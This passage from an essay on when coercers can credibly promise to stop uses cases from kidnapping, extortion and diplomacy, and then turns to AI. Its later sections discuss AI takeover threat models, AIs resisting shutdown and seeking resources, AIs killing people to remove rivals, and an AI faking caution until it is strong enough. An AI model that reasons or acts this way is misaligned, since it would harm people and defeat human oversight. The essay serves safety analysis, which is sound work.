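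A kidnapper promises only to return this hostage, though, not to leave the family alone afterwards. *Held to ransom* (Shortland 2019) reports that kidnappers often return to firms and local families that settle generously. Negotiators therefore never raise an offer in response to a threat, and they try to settle on a sum that barely covers the kidnappers' costs. For many years, pirates in the Niger Delta reliably returned hostages within a week for around $10,000. According to *The Price of a Life*, kidnappers release a hostage only when they think they have extracted the maximum ransom, so the family has to convince them that its money has run out. This deals with the ratchet effect from the target's side, because the kidnappers then see nothing left to come back for.

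Kidnapping is also more profitable when kidnappers reliably release their captives. Between 2007 and 2012, Somali pirates held more than three hundred merchant ships and some three thousand seafarers for ransoms of $200,000 to $10 million, according to *Hijacked* (Dua 2019). Good Authority traces the boom in piracy to a few unusually large ransoms. Shipowners would presumably have paid much less if they had doubted they would get their crews back.

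The 98 percent figure covers people with insurance and professional help. It excludes kidnappings by designated terrorist groups, because the law forbids insurers to help with those ransoms. Other victims may fare worse. Leadership's *Nigeria* (2026) summarises a report by the research firm SBM Intelligence, which found at least six cases in Nigeria where kidnappers killed victims after collecting a ransom. Kidnappers were also increasingly seizing the people who delivered the money. *Banditry and kidnappings*, a page from the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA), cites a July 2025 BBC report that Nigerian kidnappers had killed 35 hostages after a payment. We can't calculate a failure rate from the six cases without knowing how many families paid, but they show that having plenty of future victims doesn't by itself make kidnappers keep their promises.

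SBM also found that ordinary Nigerian gangs collected 5.3 percent of what they demanded, while a faction of the jihadist group Boko Haram collected 76.1 percent. Nearly all the faction's money came from two mass abductions, of 416 and 315 people, and SBM attributes its success to the number of hostages and its willingness to kill them. The ordinary gangs may have asked poor families for sums they didn't have. The difference in collection rates therefore doesn't show that people trust the faction more.

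The insurers' methods also don't transfer easily to other kinds of extortion. In *Insurance as Crime Governance*, Shortland reports that workshop participants agreed that ransomware negotiators couldn't use the kidnapping protocols as a blueprint. Cyber insurers compete in a fast-growing market and haven't built shared institutions comparable to those of the kidnapping insurers. Even with such institutions, they couldn't have warned anyone that LockBit was keeping its victims' data, because they couldn't see that it was.

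Governments have reputations too, but a leader who profits from breaking a promise may leave the damage to a successor. A president may have a much lower *d* than the country, which may expect to last for centuries. After President Trump withdrew from the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran refused to make a new bargain with the United States. In *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula*, Pauly (2025) attributes this refusal to Iran's expectation that it would be cheated again.

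### A stake in the target's survival

The economist Mancur Olson compared two kinds of bandit. A roving bandit takes everything a village has and moves on. A stationary bandit takes only part of the harvest, because villagers who keep some of it will plant again next year.

Suppose the harvest is worth 100 a year, and taking all of it would end farming for good. A bandit who takes a share *s* every year gets income worth 100*s* / (1 − *d*) today, where *d* is how much he values next year's income relative to this year's. That is more than the 100 he would get by plundering the village whenever *s* is greater than 1 − *d*. If *d* is 0.95, any share above 5 percent is better than plundering. If he expects a rival to drive him out soon and *d* is only 0.5, he has to take more than half the harvest each year to do better than plundering.

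Protection rackets work in much the same way, although they usually leave few records. For *Market Structure and Extortion* (2024), Brown, Montero and colleagues obtained the accounts of a large distributor in El Salvador, which recorded 51,576 payments to gangs between March 2012 and March 2019. Drivers stopped before delivering in gang territory and called the company's security team, which agreed on the amount with the gang's representative. The average payment was $8.10. A truck that paid anything paid about $16 a day, roughly half the daily cost of its driver, and an average trip delivered about $3,500 worth of goods. The gangs sometimes attacked drivers or seized goods when a company didn't pay, but they generally preferred a steady income to scaring the trucks away.

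Nobody in this arrangement promises to stop making demands, but the distributor can predict the demand and survive it, which may be good enough for a business.

The study also shows that a coercer with a stake in its target's survival avoids destroying its own source of income but will still take more when it can. In March 2016 El Salvador's two main gangs, MS-13 and Barrio 18, agreed to respect each other's territory, and murders fell by nearly half. With their territory more secure, the gangs had a better reason to look after their victims' businesses, but they also had more time and men for collecting money. In areas where they had been fighting each other, payments rose by 20 to 25 percent compared with areas that a single gang already controlled. Pharmacies raised the price of medicines by 8 percent, and hospital visits for chronic illnesses that depend on medication rose by 9 percent.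 The figures come from one large company with its own security team, so a shopkeeper who faced the gangs alone may have fared worse.

Foreign companies in lawless places try to create this kind of stake deliberately. Shortland explains that a local strongman often gains more from taxing visitors than from kidnapping one of them, because kidnappings drive the others away. A strongman has little reason to hold back for the sake of a single visiting engineer, so security consultants steer many clients towards strongmen who keep their word, and can withdraw all the clients from one who breaks it. This tends to fail where armed groups are fighting over territory, because visitors can't tell whom to pay and no group can count on being there next year. It also fails if the coercer can get what it wants more easily by replacing the target than by leaving it in business.

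### Exchange in stages

Two sides that don't trust each other can deliver what they promised a little at a time. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1980) gives the example of two people who each agree to send a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever pays first may find that the other doesn't pay. If they divide the sum into a hundred payments of $10,000, neither risks more than $10,000 at any point, and each can stop as soon as the other does.

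Staged exchange runs into difficulty near the end. Suppose each instalment costs the giver 10 and is worth 15 to the recipient, so every completed exchange leaves both sides 5 better off. A party that skips its turn saves 10 but loses the gains from all the remaining exchanges. It would lose 45 with nine exchanges left but only 5 with one left, so at that point it does better to cheat. If both sides foresee this, the bargain can unravel from the end, as it did for the blackmailer with a fixed number of rounds. Staged exchange is therefore safer when the parties expect to do business after the last instalment, or don't know which instalment will be the last. Schelling also recommends settling a few minor matters first, so each side can show that it understands the value of trust.

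The United States and its partners exchanged concessions with Iran in stages before the 2015 nuclear agreement. Under an interim deal made in November 2013, Iran limited its nuclear work and received $4.2 billion of its own frozen money in eight instalments. Some instalments were due only after inspectors had confirmed that Iran was diluting its most highly enriched uranium. Both sides did enough to keep the deal going until the 2015 agreement replaced it.

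In an earlier bargain, North Korea agreed in 1994 to freeze its plutonium production, and the United States promised it two nuclear power reactors of a type less suited to making weapons. Pauly notes that some people blame the deal's failure on slow American progress with the reactors, and that North Korea cheated anyway. A half-built reactor produces no electricity, so North Korea couldn't get much of its reward early, however many stages the schedule had.

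Many coercive demands are even harder to divide. A kidnapper can't return a single hostage in stages, and a target that gives up the hill overlooking its capital puts itself in danger in a single step.

### Guarantors, courts and audiences

A third party can make a promise believable by punishing whoever breaks it. The political scientist Barbara Walter, whose work Pauly summarises, argues that outside powers can help end civil wars by guaranteeing each side's security. In an escrow arrangement, the third party holds money or goods until both sides have done what they promised. Either way, the third party must be able to recognise a breach and be willing to act against the coercer.

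Courts can make a promise believable by enforcing it, as they sometimes do for people who plead guilty. A prosecutor who offers a lighter charge in return for a guilty plea is making a threat as well as a promise, and the defendant has to give up the right to a trial before the prosecutor keeps the promise. In *Santobello v. New York* (1971), a prosecutor promised to make no recommendation about the sentence, but a second prosecutor took over the case and asked for the maximum, which the judge imposed. The US Supreme Court overturned the judgment because the state had to keep a promise that had persuaded someone to plead guilty, even though the second prosecutor hadn't known about it.

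No court has that kind of power over a large state. In 1994 Russia, the United States and Britain pledged to respect Ukraine's borders as it gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. The other two governments had promised to seek help from the UN Security Council if someone threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, but not to fight for it, and Russia had a veto on the council. The escrow account that held Iran's money had a similar weakness, because Qatar was open to American pressure.

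A leader's own public may also enforce a promise, as with the public assurances that Kydd and McManus discuss in *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*. Making a speech is easy, but if a leader would gain 30 by attacking after promising not to, and would lose 40 when voters punished the lie, the target has some reason to believe the promise.

Voters may not turn against a leader who breaks a promise to stop. Pauly points out that some of the leader's audience may want to see the enemy punished whatever it does. Breaking a promise to a hated government might even be popular. A dictator who has crushed all opposition at home has less to fear from his audience, although Pauly notes that dictators too can lose power to rivals if they look weak.

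Kydd and McManus also discuss false assurances, with the Sudetenland crisis of 1938 as one of their cases. That September, Hitler said publicly that this German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia was his last territorial demand in Europe. The following March, his troops occupied Prague. German voters could not punish him for the lie. Britain and France responded by promising to defend Poland, which made further expansion riskier for him but did not help the Czechs.

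### Giving up the means of harm

A target doesn't have to trust a coercer that can no longer carry out the threatened harm, but the threat has to last until the target complies. Pauly observes that a coercer can reassure a target by breaking its stick, but the target will then wonder why it should obey. The coercer therefore has to give up the means of harm after the concession or at the same moment.

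Some threats lose their force automatically when the target complies. The McKinley Tariff of 1890 put Hawaiian sugar at a disadvantage in the American market, and many planters who had opposed joining the United States changed their minds. Annexation would end the disadvantage because Hawaiian sugar would no longer be foreign, so the planters didn't have to trust Washington to lift the penalty. But Hawaii would have to give up its independence, and with it any power to refuse later demands.

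Pauly's other example is Turkey's threat in 2016 to let Syrian refugees travel on to Europe. The European Union agreed to provide billions of euros to support them in Turkey. This made carrying out the threat less attractive for a time, but Turkey could repeat it because it still hosted the refugees and bordered the EU. In February 2020 Turkey announced that it would no longer stop migrants from leaving, and thousands of people gathered at the Greek border.

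Schelling describes a more permanent method. Two countries that want to keep an island out of military use may have to destroy its usefulness. If they destroy its harbour, each can see that it is gone, and neither can quickly rebuild it. The method also works for weapons that the other side can count, but a coercer can't convincingly destroy a copied file or a hidden stockpile.

### Leaving the target able to retaliate

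A target can enforce the coercer's promise itself if it is still strong enough to retaliate after complying. If the coercer would gain 30 by breaking its word, and the target could respond by inflicting a loss of 100, the coercer has reason to keep its word as long as it thinks retaliation is more than 30 percent likely. Pauly expects threats between equals to carry more believable assurances for this reason. A coercer can therefore make its promise more believable by demanding something that leaves the target's defences intact.

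Enemies once exchanged hostages to make their promises believable, since each side could then punish the other for treachery. Carthage gave Rome three hundred children as hostages but received none, so it could not punish Rome in this way for breaking a promise.

The target's power to retaliate doesn't make the coercer's promise believable if the coercer thinks it can bear the retaliation. Iran could threaten to expand its uranium enrichment again if Washington broke the 2015 agreement, but that didn't stop President Trump from withdrawing.

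The American pledge not to invade Cuba held for the rest of the Cold War, although it was never a firm guarantee. In his letter of October 27, 1962, President Kennedy offered it on condition that the missiles left under United Nations supervision and that safeguards kept them out. Fidel Castro wouldn't let inspectors in, so American aircraft photographed the missiles on the decks of departing Soviet ships. Without the UN safeguards, Washington never turned the offer into a formal commitment, and Kennedy's public statement that November was full of conditions. The pledge also covered little besides invasion, and the United States went on sponsoring sabotage and plotting to kill Castro.

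The United States probably kept its pledge not to invade Cuba because of the risks of invading, rather than because Kennedy had made the pledge publicly, since many Americans would have welcomed Castro's removal. The Soviet Union could have retaliated against West Berlin, which was surrounded by communist territory, and might have sent missiles to Cuba again. An invasion would also have killed many Americans. Because the United States already had good reasons not to invade, the pledge is weaker evidence for the power of promises than its fame suggests.

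A target's power to retaliate can also keep a coercer from ending the coercion. Schelling imagined a kidnapper who would like to free his victim but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim would gladly promise silence, but once free would have good reason to talk. In this case the coercer can't believe the target's promise, which leaves both of them worse off.

Schelling's solution is for the victim to give the kidnapper material for blackmail. A victim who has done something shameful or criminal can confess to it, and one who hasn't can commit such an act in front of the kidnapper. The kidnapper can then release the victim, knowing that each could ruin the other. The victim then has to worry about what else the kidnapper might want in return for silence, but that may be better than staying captive. The kidnapper could have avoided the problem more easily by wearing a mask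 from the start.

Governments that lift sanctions have a milder version of the kidnapper's worry, because the target may use the money this frees up to resume what it agreed to stop. A target that wants lasting relief may therefore have to accept inspections that continue after the sanctions end.

### Separating demands, controlling spoilers and sharing knowledge

The remedies so far mostly deal with a coercer that would be tempted to break its word. Pauly proposes three signals for a coercer that wants to keep its word but has other quarrels with the target, has allies it can't control, or might learn something that changes its mind. Each signal removes a practical obstacle and gives the target evidence of the coercer's intentions, because a government that planned to punish the target anyway would have little reason to remove the obstacle.

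A coercer can separate its demands by attaching a different punishment to each. Suppose sanctions do 60 units of harm to a target, and the coercer will lift them only if the target gives up a weapons programme and frees its political prisoners. Giving up the programme would do the target 25 units of harm. If the coercer ties 40 of the 60 units to the programme and the other 20 to the prisoners, the target can give up the programme and end up 15 units better off, even if it won't free anyone.

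To make a promise to stop believable, the coercer must decide which demands matter and have the legal power to lift each punishment separately. According to Pauly, North Korea suspects that the United States would respond to nuclear concessions by relabelling the nuclear sanctions as missile or human-rights sanctions. He suggests that Congress let presidents waive sanctions, that some sanctions expire automatically, and that the Treasury set up an office to handle relief. Between 2009 and 2019, the Treasury added twice as many names to its sanctions lists as it removed. This gives targets little evidence that relief is routine, though it doesn't prove bad faith, since some targets never complied.

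A coercer can control spoilers by buying them off or by keeping them out of the negotiations until the deal is done. Pauly reasons that it is easier to prevent a bargain than to undo one. But an excluded ally can still use its own weapons, as Israel did when it attacked Iran in 2025. A coercer may also need to prove that it can stop its own forces. In May 1940 a German commander threatened to destroy Rotterdam from the air and ordered preparations for a raid, which made his threat more believable but his promise to stop harder to keep. He tried to call the raid off while he was negotiating the city's surrender, but his order reached the air base late, and the bombers dropped sixty tons of explosives on the city.

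A coercer can help a target that is afraid to confess by sharing what it already knows. The target can then expect that confessing won't make the coercer angrier or more demanding. Pauly compares this to an interrogation, in which a suspect is more willing to bargain if investigators can prove they already know what the suspect would be admitting.

Sharing intelligence with a target may produce a quicker but less complete confession, because the target also learns what the coercer has missed. In Pauly's account of Iraq, Saddam's officials deliberately confessed only to what outsiders had already discovered. Sharing intelligence works better when the coercer knows nearly everything, or when inspectors can look for the rest afterwards.

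None of the three signals removes the coercer's incentive to break its promise later. A coercer may be sincere and fully in control today and still find next year that it would gain by making another demand. The signals are most useful alongside something that would leave the coercer worse off if it did.

A coercer that can't meet the conditions for one remedy may still be able to use another. For example, an anonymous gang that plans to disband tomorrow has no reputation to protect, but it can hand over a hostage.

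| Remedy | Identity over time | Future dealings | Visibility | An enforcer | A target that can still hurt the coercer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Future targets must recognise the coercer | Needed, with other targets | Future targets must hear of a breach | Not needed | Not needed |
| A stake in the target's survival | The coercer must expect to last | Needed, with the same target | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed, but the target must stay useful |
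| Exchange in stages | Needed until the last stage | Needed until the last stage, and preferably after it | Each side must see every step | Not needed | Only by withholding its next instalment |
| Guarantors, courts and audiences | The enforcer must know whom to punish | Not needed | The enforcer must recognise a breach | Needed | Not needed |
| Giving up the means of harm | Not needed | Not needed | The target must see that nothing is left | Not needed, though a witness helps | Not needed |
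| Leaving the target able to retaliate | The target must know whom to punish | Not needed | The target must recognise a breach | Not needed | Needed |
| Separating demands, controlling spoilers and sharing knowledge | The same coercer must stay in charge | Not needed | The target must see the steps | Not needed | Not needed |

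## Can an actor that always wants more promise to stop?

Most of the remedies in that table make a second demand cost the coercer more than it would bring in. It is natural to think this can't work on a coercer whose appetite has no limit, because such a coercer always has something to gain by coming back. In full, the argument has four premises:

1. The coercer has open-ended aims, meaning that more resources or control would always serve them further.
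2. After complying, the target still has something that would serve those aims.
3. Taking it would cost the coercer less than it is worth.
4. Breaking the promise would not cause the coercer a larger loss later.

If all four are true, the coercer will return with more demands, and a target that knows this has no reason to believe the assurance. People who make this argument tend to concentrate on the coercer's aims, but open-ended aims alone don't make an assurance worthless. A company that wants to make as much money as possible, forever, still gives refunds to customers who would never sue.

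Always wanting more can even make a coercer more likely to keep its promise. The kidnapping gang in the previous section wouldn't cheat one family for an extra 30 because it would lose 90 in future ransoms. That figure assumes the gang never expects to have enough. If it plans to retire after two more ransoms, it would lose only about 17, so it will cheat. Greed makes a patient coercer break its promise only when it no longer needs anyone's trust or when nobody would find out.

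A coercer with limited aims can also have reason to break its promise. Suppose it already has everything it wants from the target, worth 100 to it, and sees a 10 percent chance that the target will one day take it back. An attack that removed this danger would be worth 10, so the coercer will break its promise if it expects to lose less than that by attacking. Cato the Elder spent years urging the Roman senate to destroy Carthage, apparently because he had seen how well the city was recovering and feared another war.

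### What "open-ended" means

Let *R* be the resources an actor controls, and *u*(*R*) its utility, a measure of how well those resources serve its aims. The aims are open-ended if *u* keeps rising with *R* up to the most the actor could ever control. This can hold even if the gains become tiny and *u* never passes some ceiling. For example, an actor whose utility goes from 1 to 1.5 to 1.75 and so on, always getting closer to 2, still prefers more resources to less at every point.

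Suppose a coercer controls 99 of the world's 100 units of resources, and the target has the last one. If the coercer tries to seize that unit and fails, it will end up with a single unit. A coercer with linear utility values every unit equally. One with logarithmic utility values every doubling equally, so going from 50 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 1 to 2. One whose utility is capped at 50 units gains nothing from having more.

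| Utility | Value of the last unit, as a share of the value of going from 1 unit to 100 | If seizing it costs half a unit for certain | If there is a 0.5% chance of failure | If there is a 0.1% chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1.01% | Seize | Seize | Seize |
| Logarithmic | 0.22% | Seize | Leave | Seize |
| Capped at 50 | 0 | Indifferent | Leave | Leave |

The share in the second column is also the highest chance of failure that the coercer would accept. The logarithmic coercer has open-ended aims, but it will leave the target alone if an attack has a one-in-two-hundred chance of ruining it. If it would instead lose half a unit for certain, it seizes the target's unit, as would any coercer that always prefers more, because it ends up with 99.5 units instead of 99. Diminishing returns therefore protect a target that can put the coercer at some risk of ruin, but not one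 that can only impose a small, certain loss.

### Wanting more, for longer, and with greater certainty

A coercer that needs only a little at a time can still have open-ended aims. If it needs one unit of a resource a year but wants to last as long as possible, it has a use for every unit it can store.

The capped coercer may also want to be more certain of keeping what it has. Suppose it has its 50 units but runs a 1 percent risk each year of losing them. Its chance of still having them after a century is about 37 percent. If it could use the target's unit to build defences that halved the yearly risk, that chance would rise to 61 percent. This gives the coercer a strong reason to seize a unit it would otherwise have no use for.

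In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom applies this idea to machines. He imagines an AI with the goal of making 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to count them, and then to check the count, as long as it had no better use for those resources. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar argument in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect an AI to have many goals, and one insatiable goal would make the whole set insatiable. Even an AI that cared only about painting one car red could spend extra energy making sure the car was red and defending it against anyone with blue paint.

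Yudkowsky and Soares are right mathematically, since the sum of a capped function and one that always rises also always rises. But the part that keeps rising may add very little value. An AI that gains almost nothing from checking its paperclips a thousandth time will take almost no risk to do so. Their conclusion that it would use up everything else in the universe depends on it being able to do so while giving up and risking very little.

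A coercer's motive also affects what would reassure it. A coercer that fears revenge may stop if the target gives up the means to retaliate, but doing so would leave the target more exposed to a coercer that simply wants more.

### Telling a greedy coercer from a limited one

Charles Glaser's *Rational Theory of International Politics* (2010) distinguishes greedy states, which would expand even if they were already secure, from security seekers, which mainly want to protect what they have. Other governments can't observe a state's motives directly, and a greedy state has good reason to hide them by asking for little at first.

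Suppose a target thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a coercer is greedy. A coercer with limited aims would open with a modest demand 90 percent of the time. A greedy one might sometimes ask for everything at once, but usually it will imitate a limited one, so suppose it opens modestly 80 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, a modest demand changes the target's belief that the coercer is greedy to

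(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 0.28.

The target then complies and waits a year to see whether the coercer makes a second demand:

| What the target sees | Chance of this if the coercer is greedy | Chance if its aims are limited | Target's belief that it is greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | | | 30% |
| A modest first demand | 80% | 90% | 28% |
| Then a second demand | 90% | 10% | 77% |
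| Or no second demand | 10% | 90% | 4% |

The target learns almost nothing about the coercer from the modest first demand, but a great deal from the second. In the first section's example, a target facing a harm of 100 could tolerate a 40 percent risk of betrayal. If it expects betrayal only from a greedy coercer, it will accept the first demand and refuse the second. By then it has already made the first concession. The loss is fairly small if it gave up money, but if it gave up its fortifications, it may learn the truth about the coercer too late to act on it.

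A year without new demands is reassuring only if a greedy coercer would have been unlikely to wait that long. If a greedy coercer would wait out the year 80 percent of the time, the wait lowers the target's estimate of the chance that the coercer is greedy only from 28 to 25 percent. A second demand can also mislead, because, as Glaser points out, insecurity can drive even a security seeker to expand. If a frightened coercer with limited aims would make a second demand half the time, that demand raises the target's estimate to only 41 percent.

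### Munich and Prague

About three million German speakers lived in the Sudetenland when Hitler demanded it in September 1938. This demand and his annexation of Austria that March were both consistent with the limited aim of bringing German speakers into one state. The British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, flew to Germany to hear his terms and went back a week later with British, French and Czechoslovak agreement to the transfer. Hitler then increased his demands and insisted on occupying the region within days. On September 30 Britain, France and Italy accepted most of these demands at Munich, in talks that excluded Czechoslovakia.

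On March 15, 1939, German troops occupied Prague. Most people in the territory they took were Czechs, so a wish to unite German speakers couldn't explain the occupation. A greedy state would do this, but one with limited aims almost certainly wouldn't. The occupation prompted Britain to promise to defend Poland.

Ceding the Sudetenland tested Hitler's intentions, but it also made him stronger. By the time Britain learned what he intended, Czechoslovakia had lost most of its border fortifications, which were in the Sudetenland. Germany then gained the country's tanks and one of Europe's largest arms factories when it occupied Prague.

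German records captured after the war show that Hitler's aims had never been as limited as he claimed. In November 1937 he told his senior commanders that he meant to take both Austria and Czechoslovakia, and three weeks after Munich he ordered the armed forces to prepare to finish off what remained of Czechoslovakia. Chamberlain had no access to these records, but he saw Hitler raise his demands as soon as Britain accepted them, and this should have made him more suspicious before he signed anything.

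Chamberlain may have had other reasons for signing. Norrin Ripsman and Jack Levy argued in 2008 that British leaders mainly wanted time to rearm and had only modest hopes of satisfying Hitler. If so, they were betting on delay, as described in the first section, and it's hard to say whether the bet succeeded, because Germany also used the time to rearm.

Munich is also a poor guide to how common greedy coercers are. People remember it because the coercer turned out to be greedy, and have mostly forgotten the British concessions to the United States around 1900, after which the Americans did not demand Canada. A target should base its starting estimate, the 30 percent in the example, on all the coercers it might have faced, not just the infamous ones.

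A coercer with limited aims can win trust faster by doing something a greedy one would be unwilling to do. Andrew Kydd develops this idea of costly signals in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) and applies it to the end of the Cold War. In December 1988 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would cut his armed forces by half a million men and withdraw tank divisions from Eastern Europe. A leader who planned to invade Western Europe would have needed those tanks. By contrast, Hitler signed the declaration of peaceful intentions that Chamberlain brought home from Munich, which an expansionist could do without giving anything up.

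### Would AI systems have open-ended aims?

Future AI systems have no diplomatic record, so people have tried to infer from general principles what such systems would want. The best-known argument goes back to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. In a 2008 conference talk, which he published the next year as *AGI-08 Talk*, he asked his audience to imagine a robot that cares only about playing chess. It would resist being switched off because it couldn't play chess while off, and it would try to acquire matter, energy and computing time because having more of them helps with almost any goal. He expected it to have no particular concern for anyone hurt in the process.

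Bostrom called this idea instrumental convergence. Some intermediate goals would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in most situations it might face, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Acquiring resources is the clearest example. He also described exceptions that people often leave out. Acquiring more resources may not be worth the trouble for an agent that lacks the technology to gather or use them easily, or for one that has rivals as powerful as itself.

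The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the argument doesn't justify its step from what would be useful to an agent to what the agent would do. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he observes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To show that AIs are likely to cause a catastrophe, someone would have to show that they would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad finds that neither the informal arguments nor the leading mathematical theorem shows this.

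He also doubts that training would produce an agent with so little concern for anything else. When he asked GPT-4o, an already old language model, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that a model can recognise what is wrong with the plan, but it is weak evidence about how a much more capable system would behave with a real opportunity and something to gain.

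The philosopher Christian Tarsney partly defends the original claim in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). He considers agents that maximise expected utility and have final goals drawn at random. He defines power as the range of outcomes an agent can bring about, including outcomes it can only make more or less likely. If one position offers everything that another does and more, an agent with random goals is at least as likely to choose it as the other.

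But many positions offer different kinds of power that can't be ranked without knowing the agent's goals. An agent that is "easy to please" finds most outcomes nearly perfect and mainly wants the power to rule out a few disasters. A "hard to please" agent finds most outcomes nearly worthless and wants the power to secure the few it likes. A coercer that wants safety resembles the first agent, and a coercer that wants more resembles the second. Tarsney concludes that the theory predicts behaviour best when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, and much less well in a world of many strong rivals. Most agents would find such power tempting unless they already expected to do very well or the attempt would mean giving up too much. An AI that could dictate terms to everyone would be close to the case where the theory predicts best.

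Real AI systems don't get their goals at random, though, so we can't tell from either philosopher's argument what a particular system would want. Even an AI with open-ended aims might find a way to make its promises believable. Bostrom suggests that an agent missing out on good deals because nobody trusted it could adopt keeping its commitments as a final goal and let others verify the change. Omohundro credits the researcher Carl Shulman with a similar method for threats, in which an agent makes itself want to retaliate even when doing so sets back its other goals, then reveals that it has done this. Both methods depend on others being able to inspect the agent's goals, which raises separate problems.

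### The dispute over whether sparing people would be cheap

Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, won't leave Earth alone just because Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light. He compares the hope that it will settle for the rest of the solar system to expecting Bernard Arnault, a French businessman with $170 billion, to give you $77, which is the same fraction of his wealth. Arnault could easily afford it, but he won't do it unless he has some reason to want to.

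Commenters objected that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, and that people would be asking only to keep what they already have, which is a smaller favour than a gift. These are good objections to the analogy, but the argument Yudkowsky was attacking still fails, because a coercer with linear utility and no reason to hold back will take the last billionth, just as it took the last unit in the table.

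The better reply is that an AI might have a small reason to hold back. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* accepts that AIs with all the power and no motive to keep people alive would kill everyone, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. But keeping people alive would probably delay that expansion by less than a month and lose the AIs well under a billionth of the resources they would eventually control. Even a faint preference for human survival, left over from training, could outweigh that loss, as could a trade with some other power that cared about humans. The notes put the chance of extinction after a takeover at about 25 percent and expect about half of all people to die. They are, by their own description, low-effort and very speculative, so the percentages mostly show that a reasonable person can be far from certain either way.

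Yudkowsky and Redwood Research agree more than they first appear to. If an AI would give up almost nothing by sparing people, the outcome depends on whether it values sparing them at all, and we can't infer that from the size of the solar system.

An AI killing people for its own safety is harder to rule out than one killing them for sunlight. Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, and that the first might find it easier to get rid of them than to guard against its rival. Suppose an AI thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that surviving humans would eventually take everything from it. If its utility is linear in resources, it would value removing that danger a thousand times as much as the billionth of its resources that sparing them would use. A faint preference for human survival might outweigh the resources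 but not the danger. Redwood Research also doubts that caring slightly about people would stop an AI from killing them to take or hold power.

This danger would also matter to an AI with limited aims, since it too would have something to lose. An AI with overwhelming power might be able to prevent a rival without killing everyone, by watching every large computer, although Soares expects this to be more difficult. A critic replying to *But why would the AI kill us?* puts the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths closer to 50 percent than 99, and asks for figures on how much an AI would gain by killing.

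Even if the optimists are right, they have shown only that an AI might not kill the people it defeated. An assurance usually has to rule out further demands too, and an AI could take everything people owned while keeping them all alive, in shelters if necessary.

### AIs that could be satisfied

Developers might be able to avoid much of this problem by building AIs that have less to gain from conflict. *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (Shulman, 2010) compares what an AI can expect from cooperating with what it can expect from fighting. An AI has little reason to fight if it might well lose and could get most of what it wants peacefully.

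Training may accidentally give an AI a preference that takes few resources to satisfy, such as wanting humans to reward its behaviour. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* recommends that developers consider satisfying such a preference as long as they don't catch the AI doing anything dangerous, because refusing would give it a needless reason to work against them. According to the post, this won't work indefinitely, because AIs vastly more powerful than humanity might still take control.

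A more ambitious proposal appears in *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought. It recommends training AIs to approximate the utility function

*u*(*w*) = 1 − *e*^(−0.01*w*),

where *w* is the AI's wealth in dollars. This function never stops rising, so an AI that had it would have open-ended aims. But it can't rise above 1, and an AI with $1,000 is already within one part in 22,000 of that ceiling.

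Suppose a risk-averse AI has a 50 percent chance of taking over the universe if it rebels, and gets nothing if it fails. If it thinks there is a 51 percent chance that humans will pay it as promised for cooperating, it will cooperate for $394. An AI with linear utility would want about 98 percent of the universe, because the payment is only slightly more likely than a successful takeover. Developers wouldn't need to get the level of risk aversion exactly right, since an AI one ten-thousandth as risk-averse would still cooperate for about $3.9 million.

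The proposal concerns promises that humans make to AIs, but the same utility function would also make an AI's promise to stop more believable. If an AI had already extorted $1,000, no further demand could raise its utility by more than one part in 22,000. It would always want more, but even a one-in-ten-thousand risk of losing everything would deter it from making another demand, so the target could trust it to stop.

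This works only while another demand carries some risk. *Risk-Averse AIs* accepts that an AI nearly certain of winning would rebel, and a nearly invulnerable coercer could repeat its demands for the same reason. Risk aversion also does little to restrain an AI that feels threatened. If the AI with $1,000 saw a 1 percent chance that its victims would take the money back, removing that danger would be worth about 220 times as much to it as unlimited further wealth. It would attack if it thought attacking was safer than leaving them alone.

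Researchers have only begun to study whether trained models have stable attitudes of this kind. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) separates how dangerous a model judges a situation to be from what it decides to do. In some models the two were consistently related, though the relationship varied between models. This means their caution can be measured, but it doesn't show whether they would always want more resources.

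Training can shift these attitudes. For *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues wrote a description of a risk-averse character and trained four models to adopt it, without showing them the kind of choices used in the test. The models did about as well as others trained directly on such choices, and two of the four did better when the choices were unfamiliar. *Risk-Averse AIs* cites separate experiments in which caution learned at low stakes carried over substantially but imperfectly to astronomically high stakes. But all these choices were hypothetical, and nobody can safely test a model by offering it a real chance to take over the world.

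A reader of *Risk-Averse AIs* objected that if developers knew how to choose a superintelligence's preferences, they could give it good ones. The proposal's answer is that risk aversion is easier to instill than good preferences. A trainer can calculate the right choice between two gambles, but may be unable to tell whether a million lines of code followed the instructions. An AI could also end up with a strange final goal and still pursue it cautiously.

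Yudkowsky worries instead that an AI content with "enough" might build a more ambitious successor to do its work. That is a serious problem for an AI that doesn't care what happens beyond some threshold. It is less of a problem for an AI with the function above, which would judge a reckless successor by the same cautious standard as everything else and would have no obvious reason to want one.

Neither reply helps if the training only appears to work. An AI that already had larger ambitions could give cautious answers until it was strong enough to stop giving them, and until then its choices would look the same as those of a genuinely cautious AI.

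## An AI that threatens mass death from hiding

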